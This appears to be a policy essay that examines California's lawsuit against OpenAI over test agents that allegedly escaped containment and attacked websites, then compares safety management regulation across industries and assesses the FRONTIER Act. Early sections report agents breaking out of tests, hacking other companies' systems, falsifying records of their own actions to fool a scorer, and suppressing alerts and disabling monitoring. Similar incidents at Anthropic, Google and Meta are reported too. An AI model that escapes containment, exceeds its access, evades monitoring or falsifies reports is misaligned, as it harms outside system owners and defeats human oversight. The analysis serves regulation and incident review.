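The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims "based on information and belief", which means the state still has to prove them. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, but removed their safeguards during testing while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's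 systems. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.

California alleges in its complaint that the attack was entirely foreseeable. This claim is most plausible for the cheating, because METR had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Breaking into another company's systems goes much further, and Arnold and Llerena find it hard to believe that OpenAI expected it. The state's claim will be much stronger if it can prove that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack.

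The state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This will be much harder to prove than a difference between what OpenAI said about its monitoring and the monitoring it had. The complaint's introduction infers the culture mostly from OpenAI's decisions to keep testing, then uses the culture to explain those decisions. A year earlier, when OpenAI restructured, Bonta's office had secured concessions meant to ensure that the company would prioritise safety, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) records. A promise to prioritise safety is difficult to enforce for the same reason that the culture is difficult to prove.

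### More than 80 losses of control

The complaint says OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes at least 80 of these incidents as undisclosed. That can't be right, because the article counts among them the Hugging Face attack, which had been public since July. The complaint's introduction does not say how many of the incidents OpenAI had already made public, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many it had not disclosed.

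The number is also hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control and when it found each case. If staff knew of dozens of cases before July, the company had plenty of warning and carried on. If it found most of them afterwards by searching old records, its detection was poor before the attack but has improved since. In either case, a company that searched honestly would report more cases than one that never searched.

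Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The office says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The lawsuit relies on two general laws that are much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law covers activities that interfere with rights the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. In a summary of the complaint on LessWrong, Vinyas (2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*) explains that the state applies public nuisance law to break-ins that obstructed the use of other people's computer systems, and to the risk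 that OpenAI's testing creates for anyone with an internet-connected device.

Other states that have sued OpenAI mostly allege that it deceived its customers. In California's case, the main victims are the owners of the systems that the agents attacked, who may never have used an OpenAI product. This makes the case closer to safety law, which protects people who live near a chemical plant whether or not they buy its products.

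The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unfair practices and fix whatever is causing the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits it gained through those practices, and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. There are two defendants, the company and the foundation linked to it. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalties would be

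80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and reach a far larger total. Even so, the court order probably matters more than the penalties, since it could change how OpenAI runs its tests. It may come too late to affect the models OpenAI is testing now. A reader who replied to Vinyas thought the case would move too slowly to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is pending.

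### Why the state did not use SB 53

The state does not appear to have sued under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, and Vinyas lists no SB 53 claim. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another law. The state uses it that way for public nuisance, but apparently not for SB 53.

One likely reason is that the attack may not have been a reportable incident. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Nobody had been killed or injured, so the attack would be reportable only under the law's exception for models that deceive their developers. They thought the hardest part of that exception to establish would be the increase in catastrophic risk, and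 noted that New York and Illinois define reportable incidents in the same way.

METR's report came out two weeks after Snow spoke, and it strengthens the case for deception. The agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. However, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI. The state would still need to show the higher risk of catastrophe.

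The alleged failure to monitor may not have broken SB 53 either, because by July the Preparedness Framework was not the document OpenAI had designated under that law. But if OpenAI falsely told the public that it monitored its models constantly, the statement could be deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law, whether or not it appeared in the designated document. Making a commitment only in a voluntary framework therefore protects a company from liability less than it would if SB 53 were the only law.

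The choice of laws does not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, so a later case under SB 53 remains possible. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, but the audits could have examined OpenAI's monitoring before July.

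### OpenAI's reply and the other developers

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Pusateri also pointed to stronger safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

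Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

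Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of other incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent false information to the Philadelphia police.

These cases weaken the claim that OpenAI's culture explains the attack, since several companies with different managers had comparable failures within months, but they do not excuse OpenAI. Anthropic's tests had an open connection that a check beforehand could have found, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, and the state alleges that they had done so before. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that test agents will stay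 contained. This supports OpenAI's point that the problem is general, but a company that knows this and runs the test anyway accepts a risk on behalf of outsiders who have no say in it.

### What METR could examine

Wijk and his colleagues visited OpenAI's offices three times, for six days in total. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 detailed records of individual agents. This was far too much for three people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these as often unreliable.

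OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and could redact any non-public information. The researchers say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced some of their wording and redaction decisions.

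The report gives good evidence about the agents but much less about OpenAI's managers. The terms excluded the company's own investigation, its planned repairs and earlier incidents during training. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but did not really discuss OpenAI's "organizational failures". By contrast, the NTSB could ask Boeing's managers and mechanics what they had known about the door plugs, and did not need the company's permission to publish the answers.

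METR has since called for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and for them to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

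### Reports, changes and the power to stop

A safety management system should have given OpenAI several chances to prevent or limit the attack, including through *hazard reporting*. The complaint's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If staff reported the earlier signs and managers carried on, OpenAI resembles BP at Texas City, where audits found the dangers and the company did not fix them. If nobody recognised the signs, the company lacked the information it needed to act. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, but it is not clear who heard about it or what they did.

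*Change control* would have required someone to assess the test before it started. OpenAI was running very many copies of an unreleased and unusually persistent model without its normal safeguards. Any of these changes could have justified a new risk assessment, and together they made it more important to check that the agents could not reach each other or the internet. OpenAI may have done an assessment and got it wrong, or it may have assumed, as the railway at Lac-Mégantic did, that an existing precaution would work.

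*Stop authority*, the power to halt dangerous work, could not help while nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, puts the number of hostile actions at about 17,600 in two and a half days, or

17,600 ÷ 60 hours ≈ 290 an hour

so even a daily review would have come thousands of actions too late. Many agents did stop early on 12 July, but METR does not know why.

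OpenAI has paused some of its work since then. It put off a training run in August, and Fortune (2026) reported that it also paused some internal work on a model called Astra. The complaint says it paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. These pauses do not show whether an engineer who saw something odd during a test could have stopped the test without asking senior managers. According to Boone, OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which could keep an engineer from noticing a problem.

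Of these functions, *incident review* has the best public evidence. METR's researchers arrived less than two weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach, and by late August OpenAI had published a 37-page report and METR a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No AI law appears to have required either report. But OpenAI chose which questions METR could examine, and METR could not check whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The four evaluators announced in November could fill part of this gap if they can halt a test themselves, or if they must tell the state when OpenAI overrules them, as Braithwaite wanted compliance directors to do.

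## Why some systems change work and others stay on paper

In all the main cases the company writes its own safety system, but the arrangements around that system differ a good deal.

| | British workplaces | British offshore oil | US chemical plants | Canadian railways | US aviation | California's AI law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rules | Employer | Operator | Plant | Railway | Airline or manufacturer | Developer |
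| Who approves them | Nobody, in most industries | HSE, before work starts | Nobody | Nobody | FAA approves a manufacturer's plan, not its finished system | Nobody |
| Who audits | Employer; HSE inspects few sites | Operator and HSE | Auditors the plant chooses | Railway and Transport Canada | Company and FAA | No audit required |
| What they check | Whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The same, and the state of the equipment | Whether procedures are adequate and in use | Since 2022, whether processes work | Processes, and whether aircraft match their designs | – |
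| Workers' role | Union representatives can inspect | Elected representatives | See and comment on the hazard analysis | Can report hazards without reprisal | Confidential reporting | Legal protection for risk staff who report |
| Sanctions | Notices, unlimited fines, prison | No operation without acceptance; prosecution | Fines | Fines, orders, loss of certificate | Fines, grounding, production limits | Up to $1 million per violation |
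| Fixed rules that remain | Some | Few | Storage and equipment standards | Operating rules, track standards | Certification of designs and aircraft | Almost none |
| Observed result | Deaths fell, as they had before 1974 | Better equipment; staff still skip isolation procedures | Refineries left known hazards unrepaired | Auditors still find processes that don't work | No clear effect at airlines; Boeing's system had not reached the factory floor | Too early to judge |

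British offshore oil is the only one of the six cases in which an official must accept the company's arguments before work starts, and it has some of the clearest evidence of repairs. But offshore operators had just seen a fire kill 167 people, which could also explain the repairs, and the six cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Research on how paper compliance arises, and on workplaces that get different results from the same system, is more informative.

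### Audits and the documents they correct

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered a general explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor who visits for a few days can't watch most of the work, so the company has to keep records that the auditor can check. Both sides then start to treat good records as good work. At the ammonia depot, an auditor could read 200 signed loading checklists in a morning but might see the crew fill only three trucks. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) uses Power's phrase "rituals of comfort" for such audits and cites his warning that heavy auditing can create mistrust among the people it covers.

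There is some evidence that safety audits go wrong in this way. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could have done but didn't. Some audits had misjudged how serious a threat was, some had let known problems get worse, and others had concentrated on paperwork instead of operations. The paper describes an audit as "failing silently" when it misses a danger while praising the site's performance.

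Once investigators know what exploded, they can easily say that a better audit would have found the problem. Accident reports also leave out the audits that prevented accidents. The study therefore gives a useful list of ways audits fail, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

Hutchinson's *Audit masquerade* starts from safety audits rather than accidents and examines 327 corrective actions that followed the audits. He discussed the results on the podcast The Safety of Work, and the episode notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. Asked whether audits improve the safety of work at all, he answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

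Companies tend to correct documents because this is quicker and cheaper than changing equipment. Suppose an auditor finds that loaders skip the wheel chocks. The depot can rewrite the instruction, get everyone to sign it and close the finding within a week. Fitting a breakaway coupling takes months and costs money, and the auditor would have to come back to inspect it. The corrections that Transport Canada chose to publish as examples, such as an updated list of rules, were of the cheaper kind.

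Correcting a document can be useful, though, because an out-of-date diagram at a refinery can lead a mechanic to close the wrong valve. So counting the corrections to paperwork would not by itself show how many were useless.

### Offices and policies that outsiders accept

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in employment law, where companies in effect helped to decide what the law required of them. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman and her colleagues read about 1,000 federal court rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took such structures as a sign of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

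Regulators of safety management systems can do the same. The FAA accepted Boeing's voluntary system in 2020 because it had the necessary processes, and then did not audit it. The American offshore rule goes further by adopting a standard that the industry's trade association wrote.

Edelman's evidence comes from discrimination cases, where courts can rarely observe an employer's motives. I would not assume that it applies fully to safety, where an engineer can measure something like a mooring line. HSE officials rejected arguments in offshore safety cases, and British courts judge employers by what was reasonably practicable, regardless of their written safety policies. Her account fits best where the danger is rare and hard to measure, because officials then have little evidence besides the company's compliance structures.

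### Safety work and the safety of work

Companies can also mislead themselves about how safe they are. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and safety meetings. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is very hard to measure, companies use evidence of safety work instead, so a manager who wants to know whether a depot is safe gets a report on how many people attended training.

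*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian safety inspectors, gives reasons why companies keep doing safety work that may not prevent injuries. This work shows an inspector or a client that the company is safe. It also lets people feel they care about safety, in meetings where they will also make decisions that compromise it. And somebody has to collect the management system's data and maintain its documents. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic weedkiller.

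Inspectors encourage this because they can't easily see anything else. Rae described roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even their own managers have to phone the supervisor to find a crew, so the crew always knows that a visitor is coming. Workers at another company told Provan that they reported only what they could not hide.

The specialists companies hire to run these systems may not be able to change much. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks and that line managers' goals took priority over their advice. Physical changes to the workplace were especially hard for them to achieve. Braithwaite had worried about the same weakness in his compliance groups.

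Rae and Provan accept that safety work sometimes makes a large difference, and that a company that did none could not persuade anyone to let it operate. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, similarly point out that some safety documents exist to get work started, for example by satisfying a clause in a contract, and have served that purpose before the dangerous work begins.

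The 2019 paper goes further and calls safety work "primarily a performance", a claim about purpose that would be hard to refute. RAND's Californian study offers a more practical test. Injuries fell after citations for poor training or accident investigation, but not after citations for a missing document. Training and investigations are also safety work, so it is probably more useful to distinguish safety work by whether it changes how people do the job.

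Critics sometimes cite high death rates in industries with extensive safety management systems, but this is weaker evidence against the systems. *Decluttering Safety*, a position paper from Australia's RMIT University, notes that construction had 9 percent of the country's workers but 23 percent of its work deaths in 2023, despite extensive safety management systems. That is about three times the death rate in other work. But building sites are dangerous, and the figures don't show how many people would have died without the systems.

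### One system at different mines

Gunningham and Sinclair came closer to a fair comparison by looking at sites within the same company. They studied 13 mines that belonged to two Australian firms, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They spent two days at each mine, interviewed 151 managers and workers, and spoke to another 12 people at the head offices.

About seven years earlier, Minerals Inc had imposed the same safety standards, audits and reporting database on all its mines. Its overall safety record had improved steadily since, and several of its mines had won safety awards. Yet when the researchers ranked five of the mines on injuries and audit scores, the worst did twice as badly as the best.

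Coal Company had mostly let each mine manage safety in its own way, and had only recently begun to impose common standards. Safety varied about as much across its eight mines as across those of Minerals Inc. So seven years of uniform rules may have raised average safety at Minerals Inc, but they had not made its mines equally safe.

Trust was the factor that stood out most in the interviews. Workers at the three low-ranked Minerals Inc mines strongly distrusted both the motives and the competence of their managers. The two high-ranked mines were very different in this respect. With only five mines, this pattern could be luck. Even if trust had nothing to do with safety, the three mines where workers distrusted managers would be the bottom three one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three mines from five. But most of the low-ranked Coal Company mines had the same problem, which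 makes luck a less likely explanation.

Distrust stopped the system from working. Workers did not report incidents because they feared they might "get nailed for something". At one mine, miners were supposed to fill in a safety card for the job at the start of each shift, but they commonly took a week's cards home and completed them in advance. Coal Company workers complained that managers demanded the cards but got angry when anyone took the time to fill them in.

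Deputies, the lowest level of managers, were in a particularly awkward position. They came from the ranks and spent the whole shift underground with the crew, far from any senior manager. Supervisors had humiliated several of them for putting safety ahead of production, and one said he would not let that happen again. Other managers saw the system as "paper shuffling" or as a way for head office to control them, and let overdue repairs and other safety actions pile up.

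Every mine, including the best, had a history of bitter strikes and disasters, and managers at the better ones had worked to overcome it. At one high-ranked mine, the manager followed up complaints himself and had shut the mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Workers accepted a refusal to act on a complaint if someone had investigated it and told them the result. At another mine, managers brought in a group of respected miners early on to help introduce a programme in which people observe each other at work. Miners usually resisted such programmes, but here they came to think of it as their own.

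The study has weaknesses. The ranking includes audit scores, so a mine where people ignored the system would rank low partly for that reason, even if it had few injuries. Trust and safety may also affect each other, since workers have good reason to distrust the managers of a mine where people keep getting hurt. The researchers chose the mines with the companies' help to include good and bad performers, and an interviewer who knows that a mine has a bad reputation may hear more distrust there.

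If distrustful workers report fewer injuries, however, the low-ranked mines were even worse than their figures suggested. Later work by the same researchers also supports the finding. In *The Impact of Safety Culture on Systemic Risk Management* (2017), Gunningham and Sinclair considered whether technology, physical conditions or management systems could explain why some coal mines did much better than others in the same company, and rejected all three explanations. In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, they cite the official investigation of the collapse at Tasmania's Beaconsfield gold mine, which reported that mistrust had undermined safety reporting before the accident.

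Gunningham and Sinclair argue that the bad mines' results can't be put down to poor implementation, because Minerals Inc had a competent head office that spent heavily on the system. That is a good defence of head office, but the mines themselves plainly did implement the system badly. Even so, blaming implementation doesn't help a legislator much, because it amounts to saying that the system works wherever people are willing to use it. A head office can dismiss a mine manager and pay for new equipment. If it could not make its own mines use the system, a regulator with fewer powers over daily work will probably find it harder.

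### Whether routines build culture

The mining study suggests that a system needs a certain culture to work. According to the bridge claim, required routines eventually create that culture. *Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in England's health service, defends a version of this claim. It argues that staff who keep quiet are responding rationally to their surroundings, so the surroundings have to change first. It says that aviation, nuclear power and rail greatly reduced harm by building safety management into their formal structure and making it compulsory.

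The first part of this argument fits the mines, where workers kept quiet because they expected punishment. The historical evidence is less convincing. US airlines had gone about nine years without a passenger dying in an accident when they reached their early 2018 deadline for adopting safety management systems, so most of their improvement came before the systems were mandatory. In Canada, the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster happened twelve years after railways were required to have them.

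The evidence from Australian mining looks more favourable. The industry's safety record, including its record on deaths, has improved substantially since the 1990s, as companies came to rely on management systems and most of the mining states began to require them. But the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the systems rather than newer machinery, or whether people's habits changed. British offshore managers reported that attitudes had changed after Piper Alpha, but they were judging their own companies.

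The available measurements are mostly evidence against the idea that routines turn into habits. If they did, their effect should last or grow, and people should need less watching over time. Bennear found that the effect of state pollution-planning laws faded, and Short and Toffel found that companies kept their promises better when regulators watched them closely. Refineries still had unresolved hazards after 15 years under the process safety rule.

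One result supports the bridge claim. Californian employers whom inspectors had caught breaking the prevention-programme rule were much less likely to break it again. Some may have formed better habits, but they may also have expected another inspection.

None of these studies measured trust or reporting at the same workplaces both before a mandate and years afterwards, so the claim remains largely untested. Gunningham and Sinclair agree with Reason that managers can deliberately change a safety culture, and they think managers at the best mines had done so. Those managers seem to have succeeded by answering complaints, backing deputies and stopping production. A law could require managers to answer every complaint, but it would be hard to make them do so sincerely.

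### Conditions that several cases support

The best-supported condition for a working safety management system is that someone who controls the budget acts on its findings. BP's audits had described the state of Texas City, Occidental had reports on what a gas fire would do to Piper Alpha, and Chevron's specialists had recommended inspecting pipes like the one that failed. None of these warnings led to the necessary repairs. Because all three cases ended in disaster, they are better evidence that inaction is dangerous than that prompt repairs are enough.

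Checking the work itself also matters. MMA's supervisors counted hand brakes without watching the test, and a Boeing inspector checked signatures without looking at the aircraft. There is also positive evidence from Britain, where operators improved the condition of their platforms in the two years after HSE published its inspectors' findings.

Workers must be able to report a problem without risking their jobs. The mining study, the Boeing investigations and the British survey of union safety committees all support this, though each relies heavily on interviews or on a comparison at a single point in time. Nobody ever called MMA's free telephone line, which shows that offering a channel is not enough.

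There is much less evidence for the other conditions. The evidence for official acceptance in advance comes almost entirely from British offshore oil, and Boeing's experience counts against it. The difference is probably that HSE's engineers argued with operators about specific equipment, while the FAA confirmed that Boeing had the right processes. Only the mining study documents how much it helps when a manager visibly stops production for safety. California requires refineries to assess their own culture, but this has produced no measured result so far. No regime in these industries has tried Braithwaite's proposed duty to tell the state when management overrules a company's compliance director.

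### Where the cases conflict

The evidence on punishment is hard to reconcile. When a railway ignored its own procedures, officials in Ontario gave up on it because they thought they could not force it to follow them. Employers in California improved after being cited. But Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied mines in New South Wales, where inspectors had replaced advice with a much tougher, deterrence-based approach after a disaster. They concluded in *Regulation and the role of trust* that advice can lead to regulatory capture and that toughness can be equally counterproductive.

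Part of the explanation may be that the two penalties encourage different responses. A Californian citation usually cost very little and named a fault the employer could correct, whereas a prosecution after a death gives everyone at the mine a reason to say as little as possible. If that is right, regulators need to be able to punish companies that refuse to fix known faults without frightening the people who report faults, and the same inspectorate may find it difficult to do both.

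Monitoring raises a similar problem. Short and Toffel's results support close surveillance, whereas Gunningham and Sinclair found that audits and tracking made many middle managers resentful and encouraged them to comply only superficially. Both findings could be true, because Short and Toffel studied regulators monitoring companies, while Gunningham and Sinclair's mining study looked mostly at a head office monitoring its own staff. Still, those same middle managers often have to do the preparation when a regulator announces an audit.

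The cases also give conflicting evidence about how much freedom to leave the people on site. The best mines gave workers and local managers more say, and Boeing's 50-page procedure for removing parts shows what can happen when headquarters keeps adding detail. But at Nantes the engineer had to judge how many hand brakes the slope required, and he set far too few. Local judgement is safer when a mistake shows up quickly and does little harm. A miner who helps to design an observation programme can see within weeks whether it works, while a crew may secure trains badly for years before one rolls away.

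## Whether the approach suits AI developers

AI development appears to meet the conditions for management-based regulation. Models differ in what they can do and how people use them, so a single list of precautions wouldn't suit every developer. An inspector can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the people who trained a model know far more about it than officials do.

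Detailed rules would also become outdated quickly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that nearly every major AI law or draft assumed that developers improve models mainly by training them with more data and computing power, an assumption that events had already undermined. A duty to find and manage risks should hold up better when development methods change. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends this approach for Britain, in which developers must meet principles but may choose how.

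The most developed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, calls it the most promising proposal to date, partly because it would license outside organisations to judge developers' safety systems "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". But the bill does set one important technical threshold. Like California's law, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models.

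### How AI differs from a refinery

The hazard team at the ammonia depot knows what ammonia does when it escapes. AI developers understand their hazards less well, and OpenAI admitted in February that it had no robust test for one of the capabilities its safety rules depended on. Hazard analysis can still help them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which established methods from aviation and medical devices revealed hazards in machine-learning projects, although developers also had to keep monitoring their systems after release.

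Nobody has agreed on how safe a model must be, either. The text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weaker test than it may seem. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $100 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

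so the model passes. Now suppose a $100 million precaution would halve the risk. It would save $5 billion on average, fifty times its cost, and Britain's "reasonably practicable" duty would require it. The test in the bill would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. It also lets a developer count its customers' gains against dangers to people who never use the model. Officials could set stricter requirements by regulation, but the definition does not oblige them to.

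Canadian inspectors could still enforce the brake rules when a railway's safety management system failed, and the FAA still certifies aircraft. AI developers face few fixed rules of this kind. Kierans and colleagues recommend learning from aviation software, where developers must document their work so that auditors can trace it from start to finish. That is harder with an AI model, because nobody wrote the code that makes it behave as it does.

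Negligence law may partly fill the gap. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly fault an AI developer for skipping a cheap precaution that its competitors also skip, but normally only after someone has suffered a loss.

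Another difference is that developers can use a model inside the company for months before they release it. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use such models to help build the next ones, with less and less human oversight and out of regulators' sight. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but its framework and audit duties apply only to developers that have both spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A company that spent billions on a model and used it only for its own research could have too little revenue for those duties to apply.

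Competition gives developers a reason to skip slow precautions. A careful company loses less by waiting when the law holds its competitors to the same requirement. This protection is weaker when each company writes its own rules, since the company with the strictest rules is still at the greatest disadvantage.

Few AI researchers belong to a union, so developers have no equivalent of the union safety representatives who can inspect British workplaces. Researchers with scarce skills may be freer to criticise managers than miners are, because they can get another job. But once they leave, they can no longer see what the company is doing.

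### Safety cases, approval and licences

Some proposals would require a developer to submit a safety case before it trains or releases a model. Kierans and colleagues think better catalogues of AI risks have made it easier to adapt this method from nuclear power to AI. Experience in the North Sea suggests that officials would find specific technical faults, such as a test environment with an open internet connection, but would struggle to tell from a document whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. Officials would also have to work much faster, because AI developers may release several models a year, whereas British offshore operators had about three years to get their first cases accepted.

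A developer would probably need to submit a safety case before training and update it as the model's capabilities became clear. Before training, the developer doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do, so the case would have to rest mostly on security, containment and the points at which the developer would stop to test. A case submitted just before release could use test results, but would not cover the period in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

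State approval of frameworks would come closest to Braithwaite's model and to the approval of roof plans in American coal mines. It could prevent disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, but an agency with too few experts might review frameworks as superficially as inspectors reviewed the meat plants' plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a proposal for federal evaluation of models before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the agency had enough staff.

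Licensing would go further. Under a proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers that submitted to oversight could train potentially dangerous models, and access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part. Canadian railways similarly need operating certificates. Cancelling a licence would be a severe penalty for a company with millions of customers, so officials would also need smaller penalties for ordinary violations.

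Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not operate a frontier model without filing a registration statement. This would be much weaker than a licensing requirement, because the statement would list only the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day.

### Auditors and verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require two outside checks. Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit of whether it follows its framework. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and precautions are adequate. This second check is close to an effectiveness audit. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would need a verifier.

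American offshore operators already use accredited auditors, but nobody has good evidence that outside audits prevent disasters. Still, the FRONTIER Act has better incentives than most of the older rules. A verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so managers could not suppress it. The verifier would also have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. Braithwaite wanted to place a similar duty on compliance directors, who work inside the company.

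A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier good reason to look hard for problems, but it may also lead it to record every minor doubt to protect itself, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

An auditor still depends on what the company records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) welcomes the bill but argues that oversight begins too late unless records are made at the time and verification is truly independent. The case of Boeing's missing bolts supports the point about records.

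Few people could do this work, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checking until a private market develops, and approve any private firms that take over. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly thinks that, with only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent. Starting with government assessors seems sensible, provided the government can hire them. Transport Canada had too few qualified auditors even for railways, and AI companies can pay experts far more than governments can.

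The federal office would be busy in any case. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists its duties, which include writing rules for frameworks and verifiers, granting licences, and reviewing every report developers send about incidents and catastrophic risks.

The verifiers would take a long time to start work. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due at the end of June. Even if the office licensed a verifier that same day, the largest developers could wait until the end of June 2028 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until December 2028. Meanwhile, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to fully take over its own improvement as early as 2027.

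### Incident reports and culture assessments

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the federal government within 72 hours. The bill counts any loss of control of a model or theft of its weights as such an incident, even if nobody gets hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office confirms that developers would also report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

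In aviation, the obvious precedent, the FAA normally treats companies leniently when they report their own violations. The FRONTIER Act would limit who in the government can see developers' reports, but it doesn't appear to offer similar leniency. Developers might therefore interpret "loss of control" narrowly to avoid reporting incidents, unless officials define the term clearly.

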